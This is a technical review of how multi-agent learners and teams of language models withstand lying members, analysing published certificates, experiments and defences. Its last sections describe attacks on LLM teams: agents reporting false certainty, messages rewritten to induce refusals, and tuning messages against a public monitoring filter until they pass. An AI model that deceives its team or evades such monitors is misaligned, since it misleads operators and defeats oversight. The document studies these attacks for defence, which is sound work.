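The two-worlds argument rules out a single answer that is always right, but it does not rule out a short list that always contains the right answer. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) developed this idea for statistics. A fraction α of the data, possibly far below one half, comes from the source of interest, and an attacker may have invented the rest. The paper gives efficient algorithms that return a list whose length depends only on α and guarantee that at least one entry is accurate. For estimating an average, the error of the best entry is at most about σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the honest data.

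This works because false data can shift the estimate only slightly if it resembles the honest data. If it differs a lot, it forms a separate cluster, and the algorithm can give that cluster its own entry.

The food game is simple to analyze if every honest sender knows where the blue food is and reports exactly the same place. With six adversaries, two of the eight messages are honest, so the agent can dismiss any place named in only one message. At most four places can have two or more messages, and the food is at one of them. An agent that visits all four will find it, losing half a point for every step of the search. With four adversaries, there are at most two places to visit. With seven, there may be eight, so the messages save little searching.

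On arrival, the agent can check with its own sensors whether the food is there. Charikar and colleagues also study this kind of help in their semi-verified model, where the learner has a few carefully checked data points. To choose among m candidates, the learner needs a number of checked points that grows only with the logarithm of m. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves a related result for data labelled by crowd workers. A learner can still find a reliable rule of a simple type (a threshold) when most of the workers are adversarial, provided the others make only a limited proportion of random errors.

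However, an estimate chosen from the list using trusted data can be no more accurate than the list's best entry. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms returned lists of low accuracy, so the final choice also had a large error. A list is also useless to an agent that must act at once, such as one that has to swerve left or right, because it cannot try both options before choosing.

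### When the receivers must also agree

Distributed computing has a better-known limit of one third, but it applies to a different problem. The blue agent wants to know what is true, whether or not the green agent reaches the same conclusion. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) consider a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order. A traitor may tell different people different things. They proved that a solution exists only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal, so m traitors require at least 3m + 1 generals.

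The proof again uses situations that a participant cannot tell apart. Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander and hears from the second lieutenant that the order was "retreat". If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must attack. But the commander may be the traitor and have given the two lieutenants different orders. The first lieutenant cannot tell which is true and so attacks in both cases. When the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant did hear "retreat" and by the same reasoning retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants disagree. The result extends to larger groups, because three generals could each play the parts of up to m others and so turn a solution for 3m generals into a solution for three, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues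 also showed that agreeing on a time of attack to within ten minutes is just as hard as agreeing exactly.

For nine agents, the one-third bound allows two traitors. The certified number of the k = 2 policy is also two, but this is a coincidence, since setting k = 1 raises the certified number to three and leaves the bound unchanged. Claims that teams of language models exceed the one-third bound are hard to assess unless it is clear which of the two problems the teams had to solve.

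Part of the guarantee can still hold when there are too many traitors for all of it to hold. In an algorithm by Lamport and colleagues, the lieutenants tell each other what they heard and take a majority, and a setting m determines how many further rounds of relaying take place. With ten generals, one traitor and m = 1, the algorithm guarantees that the loyal lieutenants agree on an order and that they obey a loyal commander. With four traitors, it still guarantees that they obey a loyal commander, because five of the nine lieutenants are loyal and pass on the true order, which is enough for a majority. With two or more traitors, the loyal lieutenants may fail to agree if the commander is a traitor.

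Restrictions on how the adversaries lie can also raise the number. Wang, Delporte-Gallet and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond One Third Byzantine Failures*, add partly faulty processes, which send false messages to at most d recipients in each round. With b fully Byzantine processes and m partly faulty ones, they proved that agreement among n processes is possible if and only if

n > max{2m + d, 2d + m, b} + 2b.

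A group of ten processes can tolerate three that are fully Byzantine and a fourth that lies to one recipient per round. These four make up more than a third of the group, but the fourth must be a much weaker adversary than the other three.

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar trade-off for agents that learn together. Its stronger guarantees assume that all agents follow the protocol and that the attacker corrupts only communication. Under this assumption, the attack may change over time in any way, whereas some earlier methods required the adversaries' behaviour to stabilise eventually. The number of corrupted communications must still stay below a bound.

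With digital signatures, Lamport and colleagues can solve the generals' problem for any number of traitors, provided nobody can forge or alter a loyal general's signed order. A lieutenant can then no longer misreport what a loyal commander said. Signatures help the blue agent much less. They would expose an attacker who alters messages in transit, but a hacked agent can still put a valid signature on a report of food that doesn't exist.

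### Why a quorum fails all at once

In many agreement protocols, a node waits to hear from a fixed number of others, called a quorum, before it acts. Wang, Kullberg and colleagues (2026), in *From Bracha to Coded MBRB*, measured how such protocols behave near their limits. In a network simulator, they ran Bracha's protocol, a classic method of delivering one sender's message so that no two honest nodes accept different versions, on 30 nodes. They made some nodes silent, meaning that these nodes kept their connections open but ignored protocol messages and sent none. All 21 other nodes delivered the message when nine were silent, but none did when ten were silent.

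The arithmetic of quorums explains the drop. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022), in *Basilic*, give two conditions for a related agreement problem, which for n nodes with t Byzantine ones and no other faults come to

quorum ≤ n − t and quorum > (n + t)/2.

The first condition ensures that the honest nodes can fill a quorum on their own. The second ensures that any two quorums share more than t nodes, so at least one honest node belongs to both and traitors cannot get two different values accepted. For 30 nodes and t = 9, a quorum of 20 or 21 meets both conditions. For t = 10, the quorum must be at least 21, but there are only 20 honest nodes. They all stop because each is waiting for a 21st answer that never comes.

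The experiment does not quite show what happens when a fixed protocol meets more faults than its designers planned for. Wang, Kullberg and colleagues set t equal to the number of silent nodes in each run, so the tenth silent node may have raised the quorum as well as removing a voter. By the same arithmetic, a protocol that kept t = 9 and a quorum of 20 could still have delivered with ten silent nodes and would have stopped at the eleventh. They say they do not present the bounds as sharp empirical cutoffs. Silence is also the mildest Byzantine fault. No honest node delivered a wrong or conflicting value in any of the 92,190 runs, including some in which the sender sent different messages to two halves of the network, but the experimenters did not search for the most damaging false messages.

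A learned policy acts at every step, whatever messages arrive, without waiting for a quorum, and its reward adds up over the whole game. If an attacker misleads the agent at 20 of 200 steps, the agent may lose only a small part of its reward. Real attackers also rarely control every contaminated pair, so a fourth or fifth adversary may increase the number of bad steps without making every step bad. Measured reward can therefore decline gradually as C rises.

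Worst-case performance can drop suddenly. The base policy that takes the smaller suggestion goes from a sound acceleration at C = 2 to full speed in the wrong direction at C = 3. This is as sudden as the failure of a quorum, but harder to notice. A node that has delivered nothing after a long wait can report a fault, while the misled agent keeps moving and, without evidence of its own, has no sign that anything is wrong.

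## Experiments with trained policies above the certified number

Sun and colleagues tested the Ablated Message Ensemble with three adversaries, one more than its proof covers at k = 2, and with six in one task. The policy kept working in both cases. These results, from 2022 and 2023, are still the most direct evidence of how a trained policy behaves once its guarantee no longer applies.

### Three tasks and two kinds of attack

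The first task is the food game, in one version with a fixed list of moves and another with continuous accelerations. In the second task, the ten distributors serve 300 buyers, each of whom asks a randomly chosen distributor for one of the three products at every step, so a distributor gets about 30 requests per step. Its penalty is the Euclidean distance between its stock and demand. A game lasts 50 steps.

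In the third task, nine agents identify a handwritten digit together. Each agent sees a 5 × 5 pixel window of a 28 × 28 pixel image and moves the window for five steps. The agents exchange messages that have no human-readable format, because their networks learned the content during training. At the end, the system averages the nine agents' predictions.

Sun and colleagues compared their policy with two baselines. The first, called Vanilla, learns from honest messages and has no defence. The second uses adversarial training, which alternates between training attackers and training the agent to withstand them. This agent trained against two adversaries but was no more robust than Vanilla, so neither baseline is a demanding one. Sun and colleagues suspect that an agent cannot adapt in this way when there are many senders, it does not know which of them are lying, and the lies are large.

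The simple attacks need no training. In the food game, they fill the messages with random extreme values. In the distributor task, they alter the true demand figures. A sender with 20, 7 and 3 requests might swap the highest and lowest figures and report 3, 7 and 20, or mirror each figure around the average of 10 and report 0, 13 and 17. The learned attackers are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, with the victim's loss as their reward. In the first two tasks, all the attackers target a single victim, and the published reward is the victim's.

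### Results with three adversaries

With one or two adversaries, the defended policy earned about as much as it did without an attack. With three, it still clearly outperformed both baselines, even though only 10 of the 28 pairs in the food game and 15 of the 36 in the distributors' task were clean. Sun and colleagues also combined the ensemble with QMIX, another learning algorithm, and again found it much more robust than the undefended version, so the advantage does not seem to depend on one training method.

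The size of the third adversary's effect is harder to establish, because the rewards appear only in plots and the text gives no figure for it. In the workshop version by Sun and colleagues, the reward axes run from −100 to 0 for the food game and from −10 to −5 for the distributors, while the precision axis for digit classification runs from 0.7 to 1. Sun and colleagues conclude that the policy is "moderately robust" when the theoretical conditions fail, but they make a stronger claim on their poster: "Robustness hold even when theoretical conditions are not satisfied." The experiments support the milder wording, since they tested only some of the possible attacks.

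A policy could also beat both baselines and still be worse than its fallback, because under strong learned attacks each baseline sometimes earned less than an agent that doesn't communicate. That agent's average reward is the more useful comparison for an operator. The plots for the food game and the distributors mark it, but the text doesn't state whether the defended policy stays above it with three adversaries.

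Comparing the k = 2 policy with the k = 1 policy, whose certificate covers three adversaries, would be even more informative. Sun and colleagues varied k only with two adversaries, so their results do not show which policy is better with three.

It is also less clear which results are certified in the version of the food game with a fixed list of moves. The certificate there also depends on the vote check, and Sun and colleagues do not report how often that check succeeded. Some results that appear to be within the certified range may therefore have had no certificate for the whole game.

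Each result is an average over five training runs with different random seeds, which can hide a network that does badly under attack. If four networks scored −30 in the food game under attack and the fifth scored −110, the average would be −46. That is better than an undefended average of, say, −80, even though the fifth network did worse than −80. An operator deploys one network and needs to know whether it is the weak one. Five runs may also be too few to include a weak network. If a fifth of all networks trained this way had such a weakness, the chance that none of the five had it would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

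### Six random messages

In the digit task, the undefended classifier performed fairly well when a few messages were random, but much worse when six of the eight were. The ensemble with k = 2 still performed well with six random messages, which is above both the certified number and the information limit.

Random messages are much easier to withstand than coordinated ones. Of the 28 pairs, one contains two honest messages, 12 contain one honest and one random message, and 15 contain two random messages. If a single honest message is enough for the right answer, 13 pairs vote for it. The other 15 scatter their votes over the ten digits, so no wrong digit gets more than a few and the right answer wins easily. If an attacker could make those 15 pairs all vote for the same wrong digit, that digit would win by 15 votes to 13.

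The agents may also have needed the messages less than the number six suggests. Nine windows over five steps cover 1,125 pixels, counting overlaps, and the whole image has only 784. The attack changes the messages between agents but apparently not the final averaging of their predictions, so a team could combine a good deal of evidence without any honest messages. Sun and colleagues do not report how accurate the classifier is without communication.

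They conclude only that a policy can withstand more than the theory covers when the attack is relatively weak. They report the result with six false messages only for random messages.

### Larger subsets and a single draw

Sun and colleagues also violated their conditions while keeping two adversaries, for example by raising k above 2 so that contaminated subsets outnumbered clean ones. The policy then earned more reward without an attack and was more vulnerable to attack, but it remained more robust than the baselines.

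In the food game, k = 3 with two adversaries gives exactly the same share of clean subsets as k = 2 with three, about 36%, but the first case is milder. Of its 56 subsets, 20 are clean and 30 contain two honest messages and one false one, so a base policy that sides with the majority inside each subset would be right in 50 of them. With k = 2 and three adversaries, 15 of the 28 pairs contain one honest message and one false one, so they have no majority. Success with larger subsets is therefore weak evidence of how a policy would perform against one more adversary.

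The other way was to draw fewer pairs. At the extreme, the agent drew one random pair at each step and followed it without a vote. Its reward under attack was lower than with all 28 pairs, but in the food game it was much higher than Vanilla's.

An agent that follows a single pair takes no vote, so its advantage must come from the base policy and the random draw. With two adversaries, the pair is clean at 54% of steps, whereas Vanilla reads both false messages at every step. The base policy has also learned to act on little information. Both advantages would persist with three adversaries, when the pair is clean at 36% of steps. Some of the ensemble's measured success above its certified number may therefore come from these advantages rather than from the vote on which the certificate is based.

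### How strong the attackers were

Sun and colleagues attribute their results to the difference between real attackers and the perfectly coordinated attacker in the proof. They argue that a real attacker has limited knowledge of the victim and its environment, and is probably weaker than even the learned attackers in their experiments.

A simplified version of the distributors' task shows how much depends on coordination. Suppose true demand is ten requests for each product and every honest distributor reports this. Suppose also that the base policy stocks the average of its own figure and two reports, and that three of the nine reports are false.

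| Reports of the three liars for one product | Median over all 36 pairs | Average of all ten figures |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | 16.7 | 16 |
| 30, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 |

*Invented example. The correct stock is 10.*

When the attackers' false reports contradict each other, the errors cancel and the victim stocks the right amount, but when the reports agree, the stock is two thirds too high. This supports the explanation, but also shows that effective coordination can be very simple. The three attackers don't need to communicate or know the victim's policy if each has learned to report that all its buyers wanted the first product.

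The last column also shows that the ensemble has no built-in advantage with three adversaries, since a policy that averages its own figure with all nine reports does about as well. The ensemble's measured advantage with three adversaries must therefore depend on how the trained networks respond. Vanilla saw only honest messages in training and may react to unusual ones far more strongly than an average would. With two liars who both report 30, the median would be exactly 10 and the plain average 14, so the ensemble does have a built-in advantage within its certified range.

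In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) explicitly assume that malicious agents do not cooperate, because cooperation would make them easier to notice. They train a filter that detects suspicious messages and reconstructs what they should have contained. They warn that the filter can quickly become less effective once attackers know about it and adjust, so they train it against a growing collection of attackers. Assuming that attackers do not cooperate may be reasonable for a particular system, but an operator who relies on this has a weaker threat model than the certificate's.

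The learned attackers in the experiments were limited in several ways. Each chose its messages from its own observations, which in the food game often did not include the victim's position. This would make it hard to report imaginary food right beside the blue agent, the lie that would fool a base policy that heads for the nearest food. In the distributors' task, the learned messages had to add up to the attacker's true number of requests, so the attacker could only shift demand between products. In the digit task, every number in a false message had to lie between −3 and 3. Limits like these are realistic if the receiver rejects implausible messages. They matter little up to the certified number, where a certificate covers every possible message, but above it, a good result does not show that the policy would withstand attackers without these limits.

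Sun and colleagues call the attackers "white-box", meaning that the attackers know the victim's reward. They also suggest treating the learned attack as a worst case, since the most damaging attack is the optimal solution of a reinforcement learning problem. They are right about the optimal solution, but training a small network for a limited time does not guarantee finding it. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the results with three adversaries are good because the policy is more robust than the proof guarantees or because the attack is weak. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo also let an attacker choose which messages, agent and moments to attack.

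It is also unclear whether the attackers trained separately for each number of adversaries. If they trained in pairs and the experimenters then added a third, the test with three would be weaker than it looks. Comparing rewards across numbers of adversaries provides a partial check. Worst-case reward cannot rise when an attacker gains control of another message, because the attacker could leave that message unchanged. If measured reward rises by more than sampling error, the attack with more adversaries was not the strongest available.

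### An independent test with newly trained attackers

*IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested the ensemble on tasks in which several agents must act together. In predator–prey, they must catch their prey together. In Hallway, they must reach a destination at the same moment. In a scenario from the video game StarCraft II, three units must attack an enemy at once or it heals itself. For the ensemble, Mao and colleagues trained each policy for five million steps, froze it, then trained attackers against it for another five million. They report how much of its unattacked performance the policy kept under attack.

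| Task | Messages received (false) | k | Clean subsets | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey, 4 honest agents | 4 (1) | 1 | 75% | 62.4% |
| Predator–prey, 5 honest agents, 2 targets | 5 (1) | 1 | 80% | 42.6% |
| Predator–prey, 20 honest agents, 4 targets | 21 (2) | 4 | 65% | 79.3% |
| Predator–prey, 20 honest agents, 1 target | 21 (2) | 4 | 65% | 100% |
| StarCraft II, 4 honest agents | 4 (1) | 1 | 75% | 92.9% |
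| Hallway, 3 honest agents | 3 (1) | 1 | 67% | 6.3% |
| Hallway, 10 honest agents | 11 (2) | 4 | 38% | 13.1% |

*The Ablated Message Ensemble under learned attacks, as measured by Mao and colleagues. The shares of clean subsets follow from the other figures.*

The larger Hallway task is the only one without a majority of clean subsets. With k = 4, its certified number is at most one, and there were two attackers. Setting k to 3 would have made 84 of the 165 subsets clean, a bare majority. The policy kept only 13.1% of its performance, which at first looks like the collapse that the theory allows above the certified number.

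But the policy did just as badly in the smaller Hallway task, where two of the three messages were honest, so the excess adversary cannot be the main explanation. Mao and colleagues suggest that several actions may have enough support to win the vote, so the attacker can still influence which of them the agent takes. This may do little harm in the food game, where two directions can be equally good. But if honest messages in Hallway support both moving now and waiting, the attacker can make one agent move and another wait, so they arrive at different times and fail the task.

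These failures do not refute the certificate. The agents choose from fixed lists of moves, and the vote check may have failed. The attackers could also mislead the whole team at once, which the reward guarantee does not cover. Even where the guarantee applies, the minimum reward may be no better than that of complete failure in a task where agents succeed only together.

The exact figures need some caution because Mao and colleagues were presenting a competing method and had to rewrite the ensemble, whose published code handles only continuous actions. The results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points in the smallest predator–prey task. Even so, the test shows that attackers trained against a frozen policy can do great damage while contaminated subsets are still a minority. Good results with three adversaries in the food game are therefore a poor guide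 to tasks that need tight coordination.

The active defence by Yu and colleagues, which weights messages by their estimated reliability, did worse than the ensemble in most of these tasks. It kept 25.6% of its performance in the smallest predator–prey task and 7.4% in the larger Hallway task. Mao and colleagues think it did worse because its reliability estimator learned from specific types of attack. The defence has no certificate, so its results do not show what happens above a certified number.

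### A protocol with too small a safety margin

Mao and colleagues' own method is a voting protocol for tasks that need at least k agents (here k is the number of participants, not the size of a subset). In each round, agents willing to take part announce it. An agent stays in only if it counts at least k + λ announcements, where λ is a safety margin, and in the last round it acts if it counts at least k. The number of rounds is random and not known to attackers in advance. If λ equals the number of attackers, the protocol prevents a group that is too small from acting, unless an attacker guesses the last round.

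The main experiments never use more attackers than the margin covers, but in an additional test Mao and colleagues lowered the margin and kept two attackers. There were six honest agents, and at least four had to act together. The attackers announced themselves at random, apparently with the probability in the first column.

| Probability of a false announcement | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
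| 0 | 0.052 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 | −0.109 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| 1 | −0.191 | −0.087 | 0.052 |

*Average reward in one step with two attackers, as measured by Mao and colleagues.*

With λ = 1, the protocol faces one attacker more than it covers. It still earned more than the fully protected version at every tested probability of attackers announcing themselves up to 0.9, because a smaller margin lets honest agents cooperate more often. But when the attackers always announced themselves, the average reward became negative, a failure that tests only up to 0.9 would have missed.

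The reversal follows from the thresholds. If three honest agents are willing and two attackers always join them, everyone counts five announcements, which meets the threshold of 4 + 1, and the three honest agents act without the fourth one they need. With λ = 2 the threshold is six, so they give up. This is a small test of a fixed rule in a one-step task, but it shows that random attacks can miss a failure that a very simple deliberate attack exposes.

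### Studies that do not cross a certified number

Later work on robust multi-agent learning often measures something other than how many adversaries a policy can withstand. *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* certifies against disturbances of limited size, so it has no certified number of adversaries to exceed. A test with larger disturbances would exceed that kind of certificate, but would not show what an additional lying agent can do.

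*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments with robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic control and power grids. The researchers disturbed either one agent strongly or all agents more weakly, but did not gradually increase the number of agents under attack. Their 13 types of disturbance altered observations, actions or the environment, and none involved false messages.

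Li and colleagues found that policies which withstood disturbances to the whole group could fail when an attack concentrated on one agent. Policies that cooperated better under normal conditions also tended to be more robust to mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. Good performance without an attack, or under a mild one, may therefore be weak evidence of good performance under a severe one.

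## Experiments with teams of language models

Researchers have tested teams of language models with higher proportions of adversaries than trained policies have faced, in one case 14 out of 15. Most of these teams have no certificate, and therefore no certified number to exceed, so researchers usually compare the proportion of adversaries with the one-third bound for Byzantine agreement. In November 2025, researchers claimed that a team of seven stayed accurate with six Byzantine members, but this did not hold in a retest where the adversaries could lie about how confident they were.

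### A vote weighted by confidence

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, gave seven agents the same question and let them compare answers. Each agent produces an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then adopts the answer of a connected agent that is more confident than itself. The system groups the agents by answer and picks the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

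Under this rule, one agent with a confidence of 0.95 outweighs six with 0.8. A single honest agent can therefore correct the team's answer, but a dishonest agent that can choose its own confidence can also make the answer wrong by itself.

The method has two versions, which differ in how they measure the model's confidence. In the prompt-based version, the model is told to state its confidence honestly as a number. The other version estimates confidence from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. It averages these over the whole answer at one layer of the network, compresses the 4,096 averages to 256 numbers, and feeds those to a simple statistical classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. On test questions, the classifiers were correct about 85% of the time for mathematics and 93% to 95% of the time for safety.

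### Six adversaries that told the truth

The six "malicious" agents were weaker models with the same instructions as the honest agent, so they didn't try to mislead anyone. They answered as well as they could and reported their confidence truthfully. In the prompt-based version, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the other six were GPT-3.5-turbo, both older OpenAI models. In the other version, the honest agent was Llama 3.1 and the other six were Llama 3, both small models from Meta.

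Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions for each task on which the stronger model did well and the weaker one did badly. The mathematics questions are school word problems. The safety questions test whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming, such as asking how to beat one's wife at checkers. A third set tests common sense.

| Task | Source of confidence | Average accuracy of the seven agents, before → after | Accuracy of the team's answer |
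|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Prompt | 70.0% → 90.0% | 90% |
| Common sense | Prompt | 41.4% → 50.0% | 50% |
| Safety | Prompt | 25.7% → 30.0% | 30% |
| All three tasks | Internal activations | 14.3% → 100% | 100% |

*Six "Byzantine" agents out of seven, each connected to all the others, as measured by Zheng and colleagues.*

The score of nine out of ten in the first row does not show that the team overcame six adversaries. If seven agents average 70% before they communicate, the six weaker ones must have been right at least 65% of the time. If they were right exactly 65% of the time, their mistakes were independent, and the stronger agent was always right, a plain majority vote would give the right answer about 88% of the time. The real figure could be lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

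The prompt-based version did badly on the safety task. When all the agents were connected, the team answered three of ten questions correctly. When they were connected only through a weak central agent, average accuracy fell from 17.1% to 4.3%. In a pilot experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the same models discussed the same questions without confidence scores, and the fully connected team got 80% right. Adding confidence scores therefore seems to have made the team much worse. This may be partly because the safety prompt asked how strongly the agent felt it *should* answer, not how likely its answer was to be right.

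The version that uses internal activations was right on every question in every network. Its starting accuracy of 14.3% is one in seven, which fits a stronger model that was always right and six weaker agents that were always wrong. Those six were copies of one model, run with the same random seed and little or no randomness, so they presumably gave nearly the same answers with nearly the same confidence. Because the system averages confidence, six such copies carry no more weight than one. So the system only had to rate the better of two models higher on ten selected questions. It again scored 100% with 14 weak agents out of 15, which is consistent with additional copies making no difference.

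Zheng and colleagues attribute their results partly to language models' scepticism towards false messages, because "traditional" agents in the pilot coped with only two or three malicious members. The comparison was uneven because the malicious traditional agents were always wrong, while the malicious language models must have been right more than half the time on the mathematics task, since the fully connected team of seven started with an average accuracy of 63%.

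The results also do not contradict the known limits. The one-third bound on agreement does not apply because these teams only had to find a right answer. The limit of half the team assumes that only their answers distinguish honest agents from liars, but truthful confidence scores also help distinguish them. The scores no longer help once an adversary can choose its own.

### One agent that claims to be certain

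In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with adversaries that always reported a confidence of 1.0. Each adversary sent an answer that a weak model had given to an unrelated question, so the answer was almost certainly wrong. Most teams of seven had four strong agents, two weak but honest agents and one adversary.

On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the average accuracy of the seven agents fell from 61.9% to 0% when all were connected. The strong agents had solved 78% of the problems on their own but ended with none correct. This happened because the method's rules make every honest agent that is less than certain adopt the answer of a neighbour with a confidence of 1.0, so a single exchange spreads the false answer to the whole team. In a sparser network, the average ended at 21.0%, but the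 majority was still wrong on every problem.

The strongest test used problems from HMMT-25, a mathematics competition for schools, and four copies of GPT-5.6-sol, a far more capable model than those in the original study. Each copy solved every problem on its own, but after an exchange with three liars, the copies were right on 10%. This team had no weak honest agents, so the liars alone caused the drop.

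| Test | Liars | Confidence-weighted vote | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |
| MATH, 100 problems | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| MATH-500 | 1 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| Common sense, 30 questions | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |

*Accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after communication in fully connected teams of seven, as measured by Lee and colleagues. All teams except the one for HMMT-25 also had two weak honest agents.*

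The losses may be smaller on the two MATH sets because an agent switches only to a neighbour that is *more* confident, so an honest agent that also reports 1.0 keeps its answer. Models probably report 1.0 more often on easier problems. If so, honest agents keep their answers only when they are overconfident, which is a poor basis for a defence.

In a fully connected team, the prompt-based method cannot guarantee anything against even one adversary. It can still help when the only problem is that some members are weaker and report it, the case Zheng and colleagues tested. Lee and colleagues call such agents "faulty" and agents that ignore the protocol "adversarial", but their definition of Byzantine includes both.

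The retest does not cover the version that uses internal activations. An attacker cannot defeat that version just by typing a higher number, but the operator has to read the activations of every agent, including the hostile ones. The operator can do this when all the models run on its own computers. An attacker that runs its own agent can send activations from any model and any text.

### Scoring the answers at the receiving end

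The second method in the table, Self-Anchored Consensus, is the replacement that Lee and colleagues propose. Each agent judges the answers it receives and never asks the sender how confident it is. The designer chooses F, the number of Byzantine neighbours that each reliable agent should be able to withstand. The agents then proceed as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1.
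2. It sends its answer to its neighbours and scores theirs, under instructions to solve the problem independently and compare.
3. Among the neighbours that score lower than its own answer, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

The last three steps repeat for six rounds in the experiments. A team of seven needs 91 language model calls per question, compared with seven calls if every agent answers once and a program counts the votes.

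Lee and colleagues also require the network to be (F+1)-robust, because a sparse network could break into groups that no longer exchange information if each agent discards up to F neighbours. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. When seven agents are all connected, the smaller of two separate groups has at most three members, and each of them has at least four neighbours outside it. The network is therefore 4-robust, which allows F = 3, the largest value possible for any network of seven agents. In general, the condition keeps F below half the number of agents.

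This condition implies that the network stays connected enough for information from at least one agent to reach all the others, even after every agent has discarded F neighbours. It also implies that every answer an agent keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score that agent gave to any reliable agent's answer.

The second result guarantees less than it seems to. It concerns only the scores, not whether the final answer is right. If an agent mistakenly gives one reliable neighbour a score of zero, the result guarantees nothing. The proof also works only for agents that are themselves reliable, although Lee and colleagues state the result for all agents. Suppose a weak agent gives its own answer 0.1, a false answer 0.3 and every reliable answer 0.9. It discards only answers that score below its own, so it keeps the false one. The agent may still reach the right answer in the refining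 step, where it is prompted to prefer high scores, but no proof covers that step.

The method limited the loss of accuracy in the experiments. With three liars on HMMT-25, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 93%, whereas it was 10% under the confidence-weighted vote. In the fully connected AIME test, the seven agents' average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 58.6%.

Containing the damage from an attack does not necessarily make communication worthwhile, however. The GPT-5.6-sol agents scored below the 100% they would have reached by ignoring each other, and the strong agents in the AIME test lost seven points by listening. Communication helped less capable models. On MATH-500, strong agents in a fully connected team rose from 68% to 72% and weak ones from 42% to 55%. Whether an operator should let agents listen to each other under attack therefore depends on how much they can still learn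 from each other.

All these tests, and the tests with nine agents, set F to 3 and used exactly three Byzantine agents, counting weak honest agents as Byzantine. They reach the design limit but do not exceed it. With four liars in a fully connected team of seven, each honest agent could discard at most three false answers, so at least one would reach the refining step. It might do little harm if the agent had given it a low score, but Lee and colleagues ran no experiment that would settle this.

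Lee and colleagues varied the number of liars up to the limit. Starting with one liar, they kept four strong agents and replaced the two weak ones with liars one at a time. On 30 MATH problems, the majority of the honest agents in a fully connected team was right 86.7% of the time with one liar, 83.3% with two and 93.3% with three. Lee and colleagues note that performance does not decline steadily and consider this consistent with their theory. A weak attack would also produce this pattern. An adversary can always imitate a weak honest agent, so replacing one with a liar cannot improve the worst case. Under the confidence-weighted vote, the honest majority's accuracy rose from 36.7% with one liar to 60.0% with three. Some of this rise may be chance, but it suggests that the attack with three liars was far from the strongest possible.

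The liars were not designed to defeat Self-Anchored Consensus either. They send a false confidence score, which the agents ignore, and the answer to an unrelated question, which a model that can solve the problem itself should reject easily. A common mistake with a convincing derivation would be harder to reject, and attackers can also optimise their responses against the agents that judge them. Lee and colleagues list the single type of adversary as a limitation of their work.

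### Recognising false messages by their content

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested a team of four agents with up to three compromised. Its defence filters individual messages, so it does not depend on an honest majority. A separate language model reads each message, and the system records how strongly the message activates the model's attention heads, the components that determine which words influence its output. Simple classifiers use these activations to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. If any estimate exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the message.

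He and colleagues built a set of more than 20,000 messages, each with exactly one of the six faults or none, and trained each classifier on about 3,000 of them. Attention patterns were a weak indicator of factual truth. At the chosen threshold, the classifier for facts wrongly flagged a third of the messages without a factual error. The system therefore passes doubtful cases to another model with access to Google Search. This gives the team evidence from outside its own messages, which is one way a defence can work when most senders are lying.

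The experimenters used four existing attacks. One intercepts an agent's messages and rewrites them so that the team refuses to do its task. The others alter an agent's instructions, insert errors into its messages or spread misinformation.

| Compromised agents (of 4) | Refusal-attack messages detected | Refusals without defence | Refusals with defence | Wrong answers under inserted errors, with defence |
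|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4% | 94.6% | 23.5% | 49.1% |
| 2 | 81.5% | 96.3% | 26.1% | 50.4% |
| 3 | 77.6% | 97.2% | 28.4% | 54.2% |

*Physics questions in a fully connected team, as measured by He and colleagues.*

The defence weakens only slowly as the number of compromised agents rises. He and colleagues write that the refusal attack stays below 25% with three compromised agents, but their results give 28.4% for physics and 27.5% for mathematics, though this does not change the overall conclusion. The baseline for the last column is 39.6%, the team's error rate on the physics questions with no attack and no defence. The error rate of 54.2% with the defence is therefore considerably worse than normal, but much better than the 77.4% that the same attack caused without it.

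A gradual decline makes sense for a filter that judges messages one by one. If three compromised agents each send one message, and the filter has a 77.6% chance of catching each, it catches all three only about 47% of the time. A message that gets through does not always ruin the answer, but the method does not limit how often that can happen.

He and colleagues prove no bound for any number of compromised agents. None of the four attacks was designed to evade the filter. They discuss such attacks but say an attacker would need direct access to the trust scores, which they consider unrealistic. That seems too optimistic, because the monitoring model, Llama 3.1, has public weights, and He and colleagues link to their code and training data. An attacker could build a similar filter and revise its messages until they pass.

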